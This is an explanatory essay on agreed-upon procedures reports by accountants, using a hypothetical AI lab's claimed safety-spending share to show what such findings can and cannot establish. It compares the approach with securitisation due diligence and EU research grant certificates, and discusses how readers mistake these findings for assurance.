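> Lab A hired us to help readers see whether its schedule agrees with its records. This report may be unsuitable for other purposes. We ask readers not to use it to compare Lab A with other developers or to judge whether its models are safe. Lab A is responsible for the schedule and the tagging rule. It agreed to the procedures below and has acknowledged that they suit the purpose of the engagement. We make no representation about whether they do. No investor, regulator or outside researcher agreed to the procedures. They may not cover everything that matters to other readers, who are responsible for deciding whether the procedures are appropriate for their needs. We followed International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised). We performed the procedures agreed with Lab A and report the findings, which are the factual results. This is not an assurance engagement.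 We give no opinion or conclusion on the schedule, on the 15 percent share or on whether any project is safety research. If we had performed more procedures, we might have found other matters to report. We complied with the international code of ethics for accountants and with its independence requirements for audits. Our firm applies International Standard on Quality Management 1.

| | Procedure | Lab A's rule | Finding |
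|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | We compared total research and development spending in the schedule with the general ledger. | The notes to the schedule define this total. | Both showed $4,000 million. No exceptions. |
| 2 | We added up the lists behind the three safety lines, compared the totals with the schedule, and recalculated the safety share. | Safety spending is the cost of the staff, computing jobs and contracts that meet the rules below. | The lists came to $150 million, $400 million and $50 million. The share came to 15.0 percent. No exceptions. |
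| 3 | We selected 30 of the 300 safety staff at random. We compared their pay with the payroll, and their team codes for each month with personnel records and the approved safety list. | An employee counts in any month when personnel records place them in a team with a listed code. All of their pay for that month counts. | No exceptions. |
| 4 | We selected 40 of the 20,000 safety jobs at random and compared their project codes with the approved safety list as it stood when each job began. | A job counts if its project code was on the list when the job began. If an AI agent starts a job without a code, the job takes the code of the project that launched the agent. | 38 jobs had an approved code. Job A ($52,000) and Job B ($38,000) did not. Both began on 3 March under Project K, which first appears on the list dated 5 March. Lab A told us that an administrator had approved the project late.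 |
| 5 | We compared all 12 contracts over $1 million, which total $44 million, with signed contracts and records of payment. | A contract counts if its purchase order had a listed code on the day Lab A signed it. | No exceptions. We did not compare the purchase orders with the list. |

> [Firm's signature, date and location]

Printing the rule beside each finding makes the gap in procedure 5 clear. Readers could easily miss that gap if the tagging rule appeared only in an appendix.

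### Three sentences to correct

Somebody at Lab A will probably suggest writing "We verified that 15% was spent on safety." "Verified" implies an opinion, and the sentence presents Lab A's label as fact. A correct version would be, "We divided the schedule's safety total of $600 million by its research and development total of $4,000 million and got 15.0 percent. Lab A's tagging rule determines what counts as safety."

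A less obvious mistake is to write "The purpose of our work was to determine whether Lab A's safety spending complies with its tagging rule." In *SSAE 19 Changes the Landscape for Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements*, Will considers this kind of purpose inappropriate because practitioners can't express conclusions in these reports. The practitioner could instead write "The purpose of our work was to assist Lab A's board in determining whether safety spending complies with the tagging rule," which leaves the board to reach the conclusion. The IAASB words the purpose of its model reports in much the same way.

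It would also be better to write "The two jobs cost $90,000 together. Lab A told us that an administrator had approved their project late" than to reassure readers with "In our view, the two exceptions were clerical and not material." The IAASB warns against "in our view" because it suggests that a finding isn't factual. By calling the exceptions clerical, the practitioner would also adopt Lab A's explanation as their own. In one of the IAASB's model reports, the practitioner gives the amount of a $65,000 contract that skipped competitive bidding, then reports management's explanation that it faced an emergency.

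### Restricted or general use

A restricted-use report names the people who may use it, while anyone may use a general-use report. Lab A could publish a general-use report on its website.

SSAE 19 lets practitioners issue either general-use or restricted-use reports. Glynn (2023), an AICPA staff member, notes in the presentation *Update on Standards for Attestation Engagements* that the standard permits general use "unless certain conditions exist", so a practitioner should check those conditions before promising Lab A a public report. ISRS 4400 doesn't require a restriction. If a practitioner wants one, local law may let them restrict who uses the report but not who receives it, or the reverse.

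In paragraph A54 of ISRS 4400, the IAASB gives three examples of what a practitioner may consider when deciding whether to restrict a report: whether other readers are especially likely to misunderstand the engagement or its findings, whether the procedures are only for internal users such as management, and whether the report involves confidential information. The second doesn't apply if Lab A wants to support a public claim, and confidential details can often be left out. The risk of misunderstanding is harder to remove, because many readers will want to know whether Lab A's models are safe, which the procedures can't establish.

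Accountants also have reason to prefer restricted reports, which limit their liability. Will, who works for the liability insurer CAMICO, calls the old restricted reports "all but bulletproof". An outsider who lost money by relying on one had little basis for a claim, because the accountant had never meant it for them. With a general-use report, such a reader could argue that the accountant should have made the limits of the procedures clearer. Will's concern is mainly to protect accountants, but his advice would help readers too. He suggests that the accountant and client identify the likely uses of a general-use report, add procedures that would serve those uses, and list uses for which the report is not intended.

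The accounting firm EY supported general use when the AICPA proposed it, but wanted more protection for readers. In its letter to the AICPA, *Proposed Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements* (2018), EY proposed that practitioners use the title "agreed-upon procedures" only if every party named in the report had agreed to the procedures and nobody else could use the report. It also wanted practitioners to disclose when named parties had not acknowledged that the procedures were appropriate. The AICPA kept the title for general-use reports. EY had a point, because readers might reasonably assume that "agreed-upon" means somebody agreed to the checks on their behalf. The model report therefore states that no investor, regulator or outside researcher agreed to them.

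If no practitioner would issue a public report, Lab A could hire someone who isn't an accountant, as EY noted companies often did under the old rules. The public could read the resulting document, but its provider might have no duty to describe the procedures precisely or disclose exceptions.

The strongest reason for general use is that Lab A has already made its claim in public. If the report is restricted, Lab A can still announce that independent accountants have examined its safety budget, but the public can't read about the two exceptions or the tagging rule. The AICPA's warning may not stop people from misreading the report, but restriction would leave them with only Lab A's version. A report that supports a public claim should be public unless it can't be understood without confidential information. Restriction makes more sense for the investor whose contract requires a 12 percent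 safety share, because the investor can help choose the procedures and the contract may be private.

### Public reports on loan files

Investors in asset-backed securities, which pay out from a pool of loans such as mortgages, already have access to findings of this kind. The seller summarises the loans in an electronic table called a loan tape, and the loan files hold the original documents. According to Chapman, accountants performing agreed-upon procedures for these deals generally compare the tape with the files, recalculate the projected payments to investors, or check other information in the offering document. Checking a loan's interest rate on the tape against the signed loan agreement is much like checking an employee's pay in Lab A's schedule against the payroll.

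The SEC, the US securities regulator, requires issuers and underwriters to publish the findings and conclusions of any third-party due diligence report they obtain on such securities. Chapman explains that if a registered agency will rate the securities, the issuer or underwriter must furnish the findings on Form ABS-15G at least five business days before the first sale. The rules apply to deals priced from 15 June 2015, including private placements, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Due Diligence Providers for MBS and ABS Prepare for Increased Transparency, Liability* (2015). Before then, investors might have seen only a few paragraphs in a rating agency's report.

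The firm that did the work completes a separate form, the SEC's *Form ABS Due Diligence-15E*. The form identifies the firm and whoever paid it, describes the work, summarises the findings and includes a signed certification. The AICPA issued an interpretation on how these rules fitted its own standards when due diligence was performed as agreed-upon procedures, as Journal of Accountancy's *ASB issues attestation interpretation to agreed-upon procedures engagements standard* (2015) reported. At the time, the AICPA still required practitioners to restrict the use of every agreed-upon procedures report. Investors could therefore read the findings in a public filing even if the accountant's report was meant only for the parties it named.

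Two features of the SEC's rule would be valuable for reports on AI safety spending. The rule covers any report the issuer obtains, so an issuer can't commission three and publish only the best, as Lab A could with voluntary reports. The rule's deadline also gives investors the findings before they buy. Without a deadline, Lab A could announce its 15 percent figure in January and release the exceptions in June.

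The comparison has limits. A loan agreement states the interest rate, so a mismatch with the tape is usually an error in the tape. Lab A's project code, however, can match the approved list even if most researchers would not call the project safety work. Most investors in these securities are also professionals, who are more likely than the general public to know what an accountant's comparison can show.

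A more recent example suggests how an industry could agree on common checks. The Australian Securitisation Forum's *Securitisation Enterprise Wide Asset and Cash Flow Verification* (2026) responds to cases outside Australia in which the same assets were used as collateral more than once. It sets out a non-binding scope of testing that accountants can use for agreed-upon procedures. A similar scope for AI developers would stop each company from designing its own checks and make it easier to notice if a company left out computing. The developers' safety shares would still be comparable only if they also used the same tagging rule.

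### Pay, projects and computing data

The public doesn't need to know what any researcher earns. The practitioner can report that the pay of 30 employees matched the payroll without listing the amounts, and can give only the size of any difference. Even reporting a difference needs care if the report also names a team with only one or two members.

Project names can reveal what a developer is working on, so the model report refers to "Project K", "Job A" and "Job B". The practitioner should keep the real identifiers in the working papers so that another practitioner with access to those papers could find the same two jobs. The IAASB gives a similar example, in which the practitioner records the dates and numbers of the purchase orders selected.

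Data about computing is harder to disguise. Suppose the practitioner compares Lab A's internal price of $2 per chip-hour with the prices on three cloud invoices, and Lab A's contracts forbid disclosing suppliers' prices. The parties could agree to report only whether each price was below $2 and whether any was more than 20 percent below. Readers would learn whether Lab A charged its safety projects more than it paid suppliers, and roughly by how much, but not any supplier's exact price.

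If a practitioner can't describe a procedure or finding without confidential information, the IAASB suggests consulting colleagues, a professional body or a lawyer. It doesn't say how much the practitioner can leave out. A reasonable limit would be to remove names but keep the number of items checked, the number and cost of the exceptions, and the rule the practitioner applied. If Lab A kept the tagging rule secret, a public reader wouldn't know what the 15 percent measured. The practitioner should then restrict the report to people who could see the rule, or decline the engagement if its purpose was to inform the public.

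### Summaries and press releases

Most people who hear about the report will read only a summary. If the practitioner includes one, ISRS 4400 requires it to be objective, clear and not misleading. The report must still include the full findings and state that reading the summary is no substitute for reading the whole report.

A summary can mislead even if it is accurate. "Four of the five procedures produced no exceptions" is true of Lab A, but the fifth concerned computing, which makes up two-thirds of the lab's claimed safety spending. A better summary would add that 2 of the 40 computing jobs lacked an approved code when they began.

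These rules apply to the practitioner's summary and not to Lab A's press release. The IAASB does allow an engagement letter to restrict how the client uses or distributes the report, and the practitioner could use that letter to set conditions on publicity:

- Lab A will publish the full report within 30 days of receiving it, whatever the findings, and link to it whenever it mentions the work.
- Lab A will show the practitioner any announcement about the report at least three working days before release.
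- Lab A will not claim that the practitioner audited, verified, certified or approved its safety spending.
- Any announcement that gives the 15 percent will also give the exceptions, link to the tagging rule and state that the practitioner gave no opinion.
- Lab A will give the period covered and the date of the report, and will not present the findings as current after it changes the tagging rule.
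- If Lab A breaks these terms, the practitioner may publish a correction.

The last condition matters because a duty of confidentiality might otherwise keep the practitioner from answering a misleading press release in public. The date matters because the practitioner doesn't normally keep checking after issuing a report. Will recommends that the report state that the practitioner has no responsibility to update it.

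An announcement that met these terms could be short: "We calculate that 15 percent of our research and development spending went to safety last year, under our own definition. An accounting firm performed five procedures on the figures and gave no opinion on them. It found that 2 of the 40 computing jobs it checked had no approved safety code when they began." Lab A's publicity team may object to the last sentence. If, before the work starts, Lab A refuses to include exceptions in its announcements, the practitioner has good reason to doubt that it wants the report to inform the public.

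## What the findings establish about a safety budget

A reader of Lab A's report can be sure that the arithmetic is right. In procedure 2, the practitioner added up the three lists to get $600 million, then divided that by $4,000 million to get 15.0 percent. Anyone with the same lists would get the same answer, whatever they think counts as safety research.

The reader can be almost as sure that the $4,000 million matches the general ledger. The match prevents Lab A from recording $5,000 million of research spending in its books and then dividing by a smaller figure to make its safety share look larger. But the reader can't tell from the match whether Lab A entered the right costs in the ledger.

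The findings are better evidence that the sampled employees and contracts exist than that the sampled computing jobs do. All 30 employees appeared on the payroll at the stated pay, and Lab A had signed and paid all 12 contracts over $1 million. For computing, Procedure 4 compares each job's project code with the approved list, but no procedure checks that a job used the chip-hours in the log or cost the amount in the schedule. At the average cost of $20,000 per job, the 40 sampled jobs also account for only $800,000 of the $400 million.

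The weakest conclusion a reader might draw from the findings is that the sampled items follow Lab A's tagging rule. The 30 employees and 38 of the 40 jobs do, but Jobs A and B don't. The findings don't show whether the contracts do, because the practitioner didn't compare their purchase orders with the approved list. A reader who extends these results to unselected items also has to allow for sampling error.

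### What the findings leave open

The practitioner takes the tagging rule as given, so the findings can't establish that it is a good one. If Lab A counted every job that began on a Tuesday as safety work, a practitioner could check the start dates just as easily and report no exceptions. It is up to AI researchers to judge whether the rule picks out what most people mean by safety work, and they disagree.

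The findings also don't show that the schedule is complete, because the samples came from Lab A's own lists. Omissions could make the reported share too low. If product engineers spent $200 million on safety tests under codes that aren't on the approved list, including that spending would raise Lab A's share to 20 percent.

When a developer promises to spend more on safety, readers will want to know whether the spending is additional, meaning that it would not have happened without the promise. Suppose $80 million of Lab A's safety spending goes on tests that a large customer's contract already requires. The jobs have approved codes and the staff are on the payroll, so the report does not separate this money from the rest. Readers could judge whether it is additional only if they knew what Lab A would have spent without the promise, which no ledger records.

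Lab A could also use the same spending to satisfy two promises. In one of IFAC's sample engagements, on a medical research grant, the practitioner asks whether the organisation has received other grants for the same project. A practitioner who asked Lab A a similar question would learn whether it had counted the same $600 million towards both its investor's 12 percent minimum and a pledge to a regulator. The answer still wouldn't show what Lab A would have done without either promise.

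The findings also can't show that the work was effective. A job that crashed and produced nothing can have the same project code as one that uncovered a dangerous flaw in a model.

### How 15 percent becomes 5.8 percent

Suppose $250 million of Lab A's $400 million of safety computing went to human-feedback training for a commercial model. Lab A listed the project as safety in January, and every job carried the right code. A critic who considers this product development would subtract the $250 million from safety spending but leave it in the research total. Safety spending would then be $350 million of the $4,000 million research total, or 8.75 percent.

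Suppose also that Lab A recorded $2,000 million of training costs as a cost of serving customers. A critic who thinks all training costs count as research spending would put total research spending at $6,000 million.

| Count | Safety spending | Research and development total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's own | $600 million | $4,000 million | 15% |
| Without human-feedback training | $350 million | $4,000 million | 8.75% |
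| With all training in the total | $600 million | $6,000 million | 10% |
| With both changes | $350 million | $6,000 million | 5.8% |

Every finding in the report is true in all four cases, even though three of the four shares are below the 12 percent in the investor's contract. The schedule still agrees with the ledger, the lists add up to $600 million, and the employees and contracts are real. If human-feedback jobs cost about the same as other safety jobs, about 25 of the 40 sampled jobs would be human-feedback jobs, and the practitioner would correctly report that they had approved codes.

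An added search for training costs missing from the total would probably reveal the $2,000 million. No extra check would make the $250 million an exception, because Lab A followed its rule, and the critic disagrees with the rule itself.

The model report doesn't give the cost of human-feedback training, so a reader could suspect that the share was too high but couldn't calculate the adjusted figure of 8.75 percent. A practitioner could add a procedure to total the cost of every safety job whose configuration file names a dataset of human ratings. The practitioner would report that total as a finding, and readers could decide whether to subtract it.

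### Comparing developers and years

Suppose a rival, Lab B, also spends $4,000 million on research, including $300 million on human-feedback training and $400 million on other safety work. Its tagging rule doesn't count the training as safety spending, so Lab B publishes a safety share of 10 percent, and its accountants find no exceptions.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Share the developer publishes | 15% | 10% |
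| Share if both count human-feedback training | 15% | 17.5% |
| Share if neither counts it | 8.75% | 10% |

Lab B has the higher share whenever the two labs use the same rule, but anyone who compared their published figures would conclude the opposite. Reports with no exceptions wouldn't correct this, because each accountant would have checked the lab's figure against a different rule. Lab B would also have a good reason to loosen its rule the following year.

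Changing the rule can create a trend within one company in the same way. Suppose Lab A's research total stays at $4,000 million next year. It again spends $250 million on human-feedback training, but its other safety spending falls from $350 million to $300 million. Under the old rule, its share would fall to 13.75 percent. But in January Lab A adds a broad project called "model behaviour" to the approved list, so it now counts $250 million of work it previously left out. It reports $800 million of safety spending and announces that its share has risen from 15 to 20 percent.

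When a practitioner repeats an engagement, the IAASB requires them to consider whether changed circumstances call for new terms. That would be a good time to add a procedure that recalculates the new year's share using the old list. The report would then give both 20 and 13.75 percent, so readers could see how much of the rise came from changing the list.

Another of IFAC's examples suggests a way to involve people outside management. A company's shareholders and managers sign a set of targets every year, and at year-end the shareholders appoint a practitioner to compare the results with the targets. If Lab A's investors had to sign the tagging rule as well as the target, they could object to "model behaviour" before it raised the figure.

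### Is such a report worthless?

A critic could reasonably call a report worthless if its findings are equally consistent with 15 percent and 5.8 percent. Lab A wrote the tagging rule, prepared the schedule and agreed to the procedures, and the accountant gave no opinion on any of it. Readers wanted to know how much Lab A spends on safety, but learned only that its documents mostly agree with one another. The report could do harm if lawmakers accepted it and stopped asking for a common definition of safety spending.

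One reply is that the report forces Lab A to reveal its definition. Before the report, the public had only the claim that 15 percent of research spending went to safety. The report adds the tagging rule, the total and the period, which are enough to start a useful argument.

The report also ties the claim to the payroll and the ledger, which Lab A keeps for other reasons and can't easily change to support a press release. This makes it riskier to invent staff or spending. If 30 of the 300 people on Lab A's safety list didn't exist, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96 percent of the time, and the practitioner would find that name missing from the payroll. To avoid this, Lab A would have to forge payroll records too, which would involve more people in the fraud.

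The critic is right that an accountant's check of the division doesn't make 15 percent a measure of how seriously Lab A takes safety. But that doesn't make the whole report worthless. The IAASB makes a modest claim for these reports. It says their value comes from the practitioner's compliance with professional standards and from clear communication of the procedures and findings.

The reply's best point is about revealing the definition, though it depends on how much Lab A discloses. An outsider learns very little from a tagging rule that refers to "approved project codes" without descriptions of the projects and the cost of each. The point about records is strong for staff and contracts but much weaker for computing, because Lab A produces both the job log and the schedule.

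The report makes it harder for a developer to inflate its safety budget by inventing employees. This matters less than it seems to, because a developer that wants a higher safety share can instead broaden its tagging rule, which is easy and produces no exceptions. Anyone can check for this by comparing this year's published rule with last year's.

### How accountants check research grants

EU research grants show what similar checks can do when someone other than the claimant writes the rules. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, reimburses many participants for what they spend. Unless the project receives a fixed lump sum, a participant that asks for at least €430,000 over a project must supply a Certificate on the Financial Statements, according to UKRO's *Template for the Certificate on the Financial Statements Updated*. Despite its name, the certificate is an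 agreed-upon procedures report under ISRS 4400, like Lab A's.

*Assessment of eligible costs and desk check control* (2026), the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation's call for an auditor to check its own grant, includes a version of the template dated 1 March 2025. The template covers EU grants in general and includes options for Horizon Europe. The practitioner may not change the template's checklist and must be independent of the participant. For each standard finding, the practitioner answers yes, no or not applicable. "No" means that the practitioner either found an exception or couldn't perform the check, for example because data were missing.

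For staff costs, the practitioner selects 10 percent of the people at random, with a minimum of ten. Lab A's sample of 30 from 300 employees would meet that requirement exactly. The grant checks go further than Lab A's. The practitioner looks at employment contracts, at least two salary payments per person per year, and monthly declarations of the days each person worked on the project, signed by both the employee and a supervisor. If the participant uses another reliable system for recording time, the practitioner checks that instead.

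The practitioner also recalculates the cost. DG ECHO's *Certificate on the Financial Statement (CFS)* (2025), a nearly identical template for the EU's humanitarian grants, sets out the formula. A full-time employee can charge at most 215 days a year, and the limit falls in proportion for part-time staff and shorter periods. If a full-time researcher costs her employer €86,000 a year, her daily rate is €86,000 divided by 215, or €400. If she works on the project for 50 days, the employer can claim €20,000.

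One of the standard findings is that the costs "were eligible". The grant agreement defines that word by setting conditions that a cost must meet, whereas in Lab A's report it would be as open to argument as "reasonable". Under the agreement, the participant must actually have incurred the cost during the project, must be able to show a direct link to the project's activities, and must not have charged it to another EU grant. The template also defines "excessive" spending as paying 25 percent more than market rates or the participant's usual practice.

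### What auditors find in grant claims

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending, examines a sample of research projects every year. Its report on 2024 covered 99 projects, according to Ufuk Avrupa's *European Court of Auditors has published its annual report 2024 financial year* (2025), a summary from Turkey's contact point for EU research programmes. The Court found measurable errors in 26 projects and errors in staff costs in 24. Some participants had claimed estimated rather than actual costs, and some had claimed project work on days when the employee was absent.

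Simpler rules haven't clearly reduced errors so far. Horizon Europe replaced hourly rates with the daily rates described above, but the Court found no significant difference in eligibility errors between the new programme and the old one. In 5 of the 34 Horizon Europe projects, participants still used the old method or didn't fully follow the new rules, which led to incorrect claims in 3 of the projects.

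Errors in staff costs are also an old problem. Science|Business' *Horizon participation still wrapped in red tape, say auditors* reported that in 2019 research made up half of the spending in its part of the EU budget but 78 percent of the errors. Most of the errors were mistakes in calculating staff costs.

These figures count a project with one small mistake the same as one with a large mistake, so they don't mean that a quarter of the money was wrongly spent. The Court separately estimates the share of money affected by errors. The Brussels Times' *The devil in the details* reported that this error rate rose from 3.6 percent in 2024 to 3.8 percent in 2025 for the EU budget as a whole, and that ineligible costs and projects were among the most common problems. The Court treats any rate above 2 percent as material. The Brussels Times' *Annual audit of errors in EU spending starts discharge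 procedure* reported that the 2024 rate was also material for the part of the budget that consists mostly of research.

The figures show that errors remain common in a system that requires certificates for larger claims and has detailed written rules, but they don't establish that the certificates are ineffective. Ufuk Avrupa's summary doesn't separate claims that had certificates from claims that didn't. Accountants missed a great deal if most of the 26 projects with errors had certificates, but the certificates may work well if few of them did. The count also leaves out mistakes that participants corrected before they sent in their claims, perhaps because an accountant had found them.

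### What carries over to Lab A

Much of the certificate's design, including its fixed checklist, would work for AI safety spending without agreement on what safety is. If practitioners answered "no" when a check proved impossible, it would be harder to drop an awkward procedure quietly. The template also requires practitioners to state how much money each problem affects, as Lab A's practitioner did for the two jobs.

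Monthly time declarations would be a larger change for Lab A. Its tagging rule counts all the pay of anyone in a listed team, so several of the staff-cost errors that the Court found couldn't occur there. If Lab A's safety staff recorded 80 percent of their time as safety work, the staff line would fall from $150 million to $120 million and the safety share would fall to 14.25 percent.

The word "error" fits Lab A less well. The Court counted it as an error when participants charged the EU for conferences not directly connected with the project, because the grant rules require a direct connection. The participants had accepted those rules and couldn't change them afterwards. Lab A can commit an error only by breaking its own rule, so it can reduce its errors by loosening that rule. If it counted every research job as safety, no job could have the wrong code, and its safety share would be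 far higher.

The EU funder, its fraud investigators and the Court can also audit the same costs after a certificate is issued, and the public knows about the 26 projects only because the Court did its own checks. Nobody has a similar right to inspect Lab A's logs. Its investors could ask for that right, and could have a second firm recheck a random sample of jobs each year.

The EU is trying to rely less on cost checks. The Commission wants lump sums to make up at least half of Horizon Europe's call budget by 2027, although they accounted for only 15 percent of grants in 2024. Lump sums shift attention from what a project cost to what it did, which is closer to what most people want to know about safety research. But somebody then has to judge the work, and the Commission had not completed its technical reviews of finished projects when the Court reported. Lab A's readers would find the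 work harder to judge, because no grant agreement describes what its safety teams were supposed to produce.

An investor or a regulator could supply part of what is missing by writing its own eligibility rules, which wouldn't have to define safety. One rule might exclude any job that trained a model Lab A later released to customers. A practitioner could check this by comparing the models named in the job log with a list of released models. Under such a rule, the $250 million of human-feedback training would appear in the report as an exception.

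## How readers mistake findings for assurance

Most people who learn about Lab A's report will do so from a news story or an investor's note. The writer will probably be used to audits and have room for only one sentence about the five procedures. That writer can easily copy the facts correctly and still mislead readers about what the accountant did.

### Four sentences about Lab A

The practitioner compared Lab A's $4,000 million research total with the ledger and wrote "no exceptions" beside it. A reporter might then write, "Lab A's research budget passed its audit with no exceptions." But an accountant who gives an opinion first decides how much evidence it needs, and nobody made that decision here. Under AT 201, the PCAOB's standard for these engagements, the practitioner doesn't have to work out how the agreed procedures differ from the ones an examination would have required.

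The number of exceptions therefore depends heavily on how much the developer lets the accountant check. If Lab A had agreed to only one procedure, dividing $600 million by $4,000 million, its report would contain no exceptions. A reader who ranked developers by their number of exceptions would prefer that report to the real one, in which Lab A let the accountant examine its computing jobs.

An investor's note might claim, "Accountants confirmed that 95 percent of Lab A's $400 million in safety computing is correctly labelled." The 95 percent is the share of sampled jobs, 38 of 40, that had an approved code. It doesn't measure the share of dollars, and up to about 15 percent of all the jobs could plausibly lack an approved code.

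Readers can also be misled by checks on a different part of the budget. Suppose the selected employees and jobs cost the average for their lists:

| Line | Claimed spending | Cost of the items selected | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $150 million | $15 million | 10% |
| Computing | $400 million | $0.8 million | 0.2% |
| Contracts | $50 million | $44 million | 88% |
| Total | $600 million | $59.8 million | 10% |

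The accountants inspected every large contract, but contracts are the smallest line of spending. The computing figure is eight times as large, and they barely sampled it. A reader who saw only the finding about contracts could easily come away with a good impression of the computing figure too.

The mistake in "Accountants agree that 15 percent of Lab A's research spending goes to safety" is harder to catch because the figure of 15.0 percent does appear in a report that an accounting firm signed. The accountants confirmed the division, but Lab A decided which spending to count. The same firm could just as readily confirm the division that produces 5.8 percent under a critic's definitions. The name of the engagement probably adds to the confusion, because the parties agreed on the procedures, not the result.

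The last sentence, "Independent auditors checked Lab A's safety budget," is the most natural one to write. "Independent" accurately describes the firm, because Lab A's practitioner agreed to meet independence requirements. But readers may also wrongly infer that the firm decided what to check, when an independent accountant can perform a narrow list of procedures that a developer proposed. For another developer, the firm itself could lack independence, since ISRS 4400 doesn't require it. A reporter who assumes that all accountants are independent has no reason to look for the line in the report that covers independence.

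### What studies of readers have found

Published experiments on how people read agreed-upon procedures reports are hard to find. The closest research covers full audits and reports that give different levels of assurance. It can suggest which mistakes are likely, but not how common they would be among Lab A's readers.

*Another Piece of the “Expectations Gap”* (Bedard, Sutton and colleagues, 2012) surveyed professional and nonprofessional investors about the information companies publish in annual reports and on their websites. An auditor's opinion covers the financial statements, but many investors in both groups believed auditors had also audited information outside them. The professionals were more likely to identify the audited parts correctly.

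This resembles the mistake of extending findings to the whole budget, because the investors assumed the auditor had worked on material that only appeared near the audited figures. If Lab A published its report beside a long account of its safety research, some readers would probably assume that the accountants had checked the account too. Bedard and colleagues also found some evidence that investors use certain kinds of information more often when they believe it has been audited. A developer can therefore benefit from the misunderstanding without writing anything false. An important limit of the survey here is that it concerned information no auditor had reported on, while Lab A's readers would have a report in which the accountants expressly state that they give no opinion.

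*Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels* (Low and Boo, 2012) describes an experiment in which some participants assessed a report giving reasonable assurance, as in an examination, and others assessed a report giving limited assurance, as in a review. Within each group, some reports included "contrasting statements", which compared the amount of evidence the accountant had collected and the resulting level of assurance. This design separates the effect of the statements from the effect of the work itself.

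All four versions gave readers some assurance, so the experiment tested whether people can tell more assurance from less, not whether they can recognise a report that gives none. That may be easier, because the practitioner says plainly that the report gives no opinion, or harder, because a table of five completed checks looks more like evidence than a short paragraph of opinion does. *Communicating Assurance Using Practitioner-Customized Procedures* (Vera-Muñoz, Gaynor and Kinney, 2020) is closer to Lab A's case because it studies procedures that a practitioner tailors to the engagement, but those procedures are also meant to convey assurance.

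Researchers could adapt Low and Boo's design without much difficulty to test whether readers mistake Lab A's findings for assurance. They could give one group of readers the findings with the usual disclaimer, a second group the same findings with a contrasting statement, and a third group an examination opinion on the 15 percent. They could then ask everyone how likely it is that an outside expert would put Lab A's safety share within two percentage points of 15. If the first group were about as confident as the third, the disclaimer would have failed.

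There is much more research on audits. *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020) reviewed 88 articles, most of them based on surveys, on the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors do. Researchers most often identified a gap concerning fraud. In a 1991 American study, for example, judges expected auditors to search for it actively. The review included some weaker papers for completeness, and the size of the gap varies between studies, but the result on fraud suggests that a newspaper might also write about Lab A, "Accountants found no evidence of fraud." That would be true, but readers would learn very little from it about any kind of fraud that the five procedures could not have detected.

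Quick also describes Porter's 1993 distinction between expecting more than auditors could reasonably deliver and expecting something reasonable that they fail to deliver. Lab A's report could disappoint readers in both ways. A reader might expect the accountant to settle whether human-feedback training is safety research, which no accountant can do while researchers disagree about it. Another might reasonably expect the accountant to have compared contract purchase orders with the approved safety list, which Lab A's practitioner didn't do. Better explanations would help the first reader, but the second needs another procedure, which would take an hour or two. A warning that the procedures may not meet every reader's needs is a poor substitute for that work.

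### Whether warnings and restrictions help

The practitioner's report on Lab A already includes several warnings, including that the practitioner gives no opinion, but readers may still mistake its findings for assurance. Hatherly, Innes and Brown (1991), one of the studies Quick lists, found that an expanded auditor's report changed the perceptions of MBA students in the UK. This is some reason to think that wording matters, but changed perceptions aren't always more accurate, and students in a study probably read more carefully than people skimming the news.

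A statement of what an opinion would have required seems worth adding, because it gives readers something to compare the report with. Lab A's practitioner could write: "To give an opinion on the 15 percent, we would have had to decide how much evidence we needed and whether Lab A's definition of safety was suitable. We did neither, and instead performed five checks that Lab A agreed to." This is more informative than "this is not an assurance engagement", which means little to readers who don't know what assurance is.

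Neither version helps people who never open the report. The practitioner's conditions on Lab A's announcements probably matter more for them than anything in the report, because a journalist is likely to start from the announcement.

Restricting the report to named readers should reduce misunderstanding among those readers, especially if they helped choose the procedures. But limiting it to professionals may not help much, since many of the professional investors in the survey by Bedard and colleagues were also wrong about what auditors had audited. Restriction also leaves the public with only Lab A's announcement.

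When standard-setters revised their rules on agreed-upon procedures reports, they and the people they consulted expected some users to misread the reports. The AICPA opened the reports to general use and, according to Journal of Accountancy, required new disclosures to address that risk.

When the IAASB consulted on ISRS 4400, the AUASB, which sets auditing standards in Australia, observed that users expect more from practitioners, and therefore expect some independence, although the ethics code requires none for this work. It thought practitioners should meet some independence requirements, which could be much lighter than those for assurance. Australia's own standard at the time required the same independence as for other assurance engagements. The IAASB instead requires practitioners working under ISRS 4400 to state whether any independence requirements applied. This statement helps careful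 readers, but people who assume independence are unlikely to look for it.

The Australian standard, ASRS 4400, also addressed the problem before the work began. The version the AUASB published let a practitioner accept the work only if the intended users didn't need assurance. ISRS 4400 treats a need for assurance as one of several signs that the procedures may be unsuitable. The Australian condition would protect Lab A's readers better, because many of them want to know whether the 15 percent figure is right.

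### The ban on "nothing came to my attention"

Readers can easily mistake negative assurance for an opinion, so paragraph .24 of AT 201 forbids US accountants to give it in an agreed-upon procedures report. Negative assurance is the kind of conclusion accountants give in a review, where they report that they know of no problem without stating that the figures are right. The PCAOB's example of the forbidden wording begins "nothing came to my attention that caused me to believe".

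The ban is at least 25 years old. AT 201 comes from AICPA standards that applied to subject matter for periods ending on or after 1 June 2001. The PCAOB kept the ban when it amended other parts of the text, effective at the end of 2016.

The rule is sensible because the amount of work behind the sentence can vary so much. An accountant who had opened none of Lab A's files could truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention. A review gives readers some protection against this because the practitioner must do enough work to support a conclusion. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the parties can agree to as little work as they like, provided the accountant does more than read the schedule. Five narrow checks could then support a sentence that appeared to cover the whole $600 million.

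The PCAOB applies the same reasoning to individual findings. In one of its examples, an accountant inspects a sample of shipping documents for dates after 31 December. The accountant cannot report that "nothing came to my attention" but can report that none of the sampled documents had a date after 31 December, because a reader can then see exactly what the accountant looked for.

In another example, however, the PCAOB accepts "No exceptions were found as a result of applying the procedure." The forbidden phrase resembled an opinion and referred to the accountant's general awareness, whereas this one refers to the result of a particular check. Accountants see that difference, but readers outside the profession could easily take the same reassurance from both, and a reporter is most likely to quote the accepted phrase.

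Lab A's practitioner can avoid the problem by following the shipping example throughout. Instead of "No exceptions" beside procedure 3, the report could state that the pay of all 30 employees matched the payroll and that their team codes for each month were on the approved list. This wording is longer, but much harder to turn into a headline about a clean audit.

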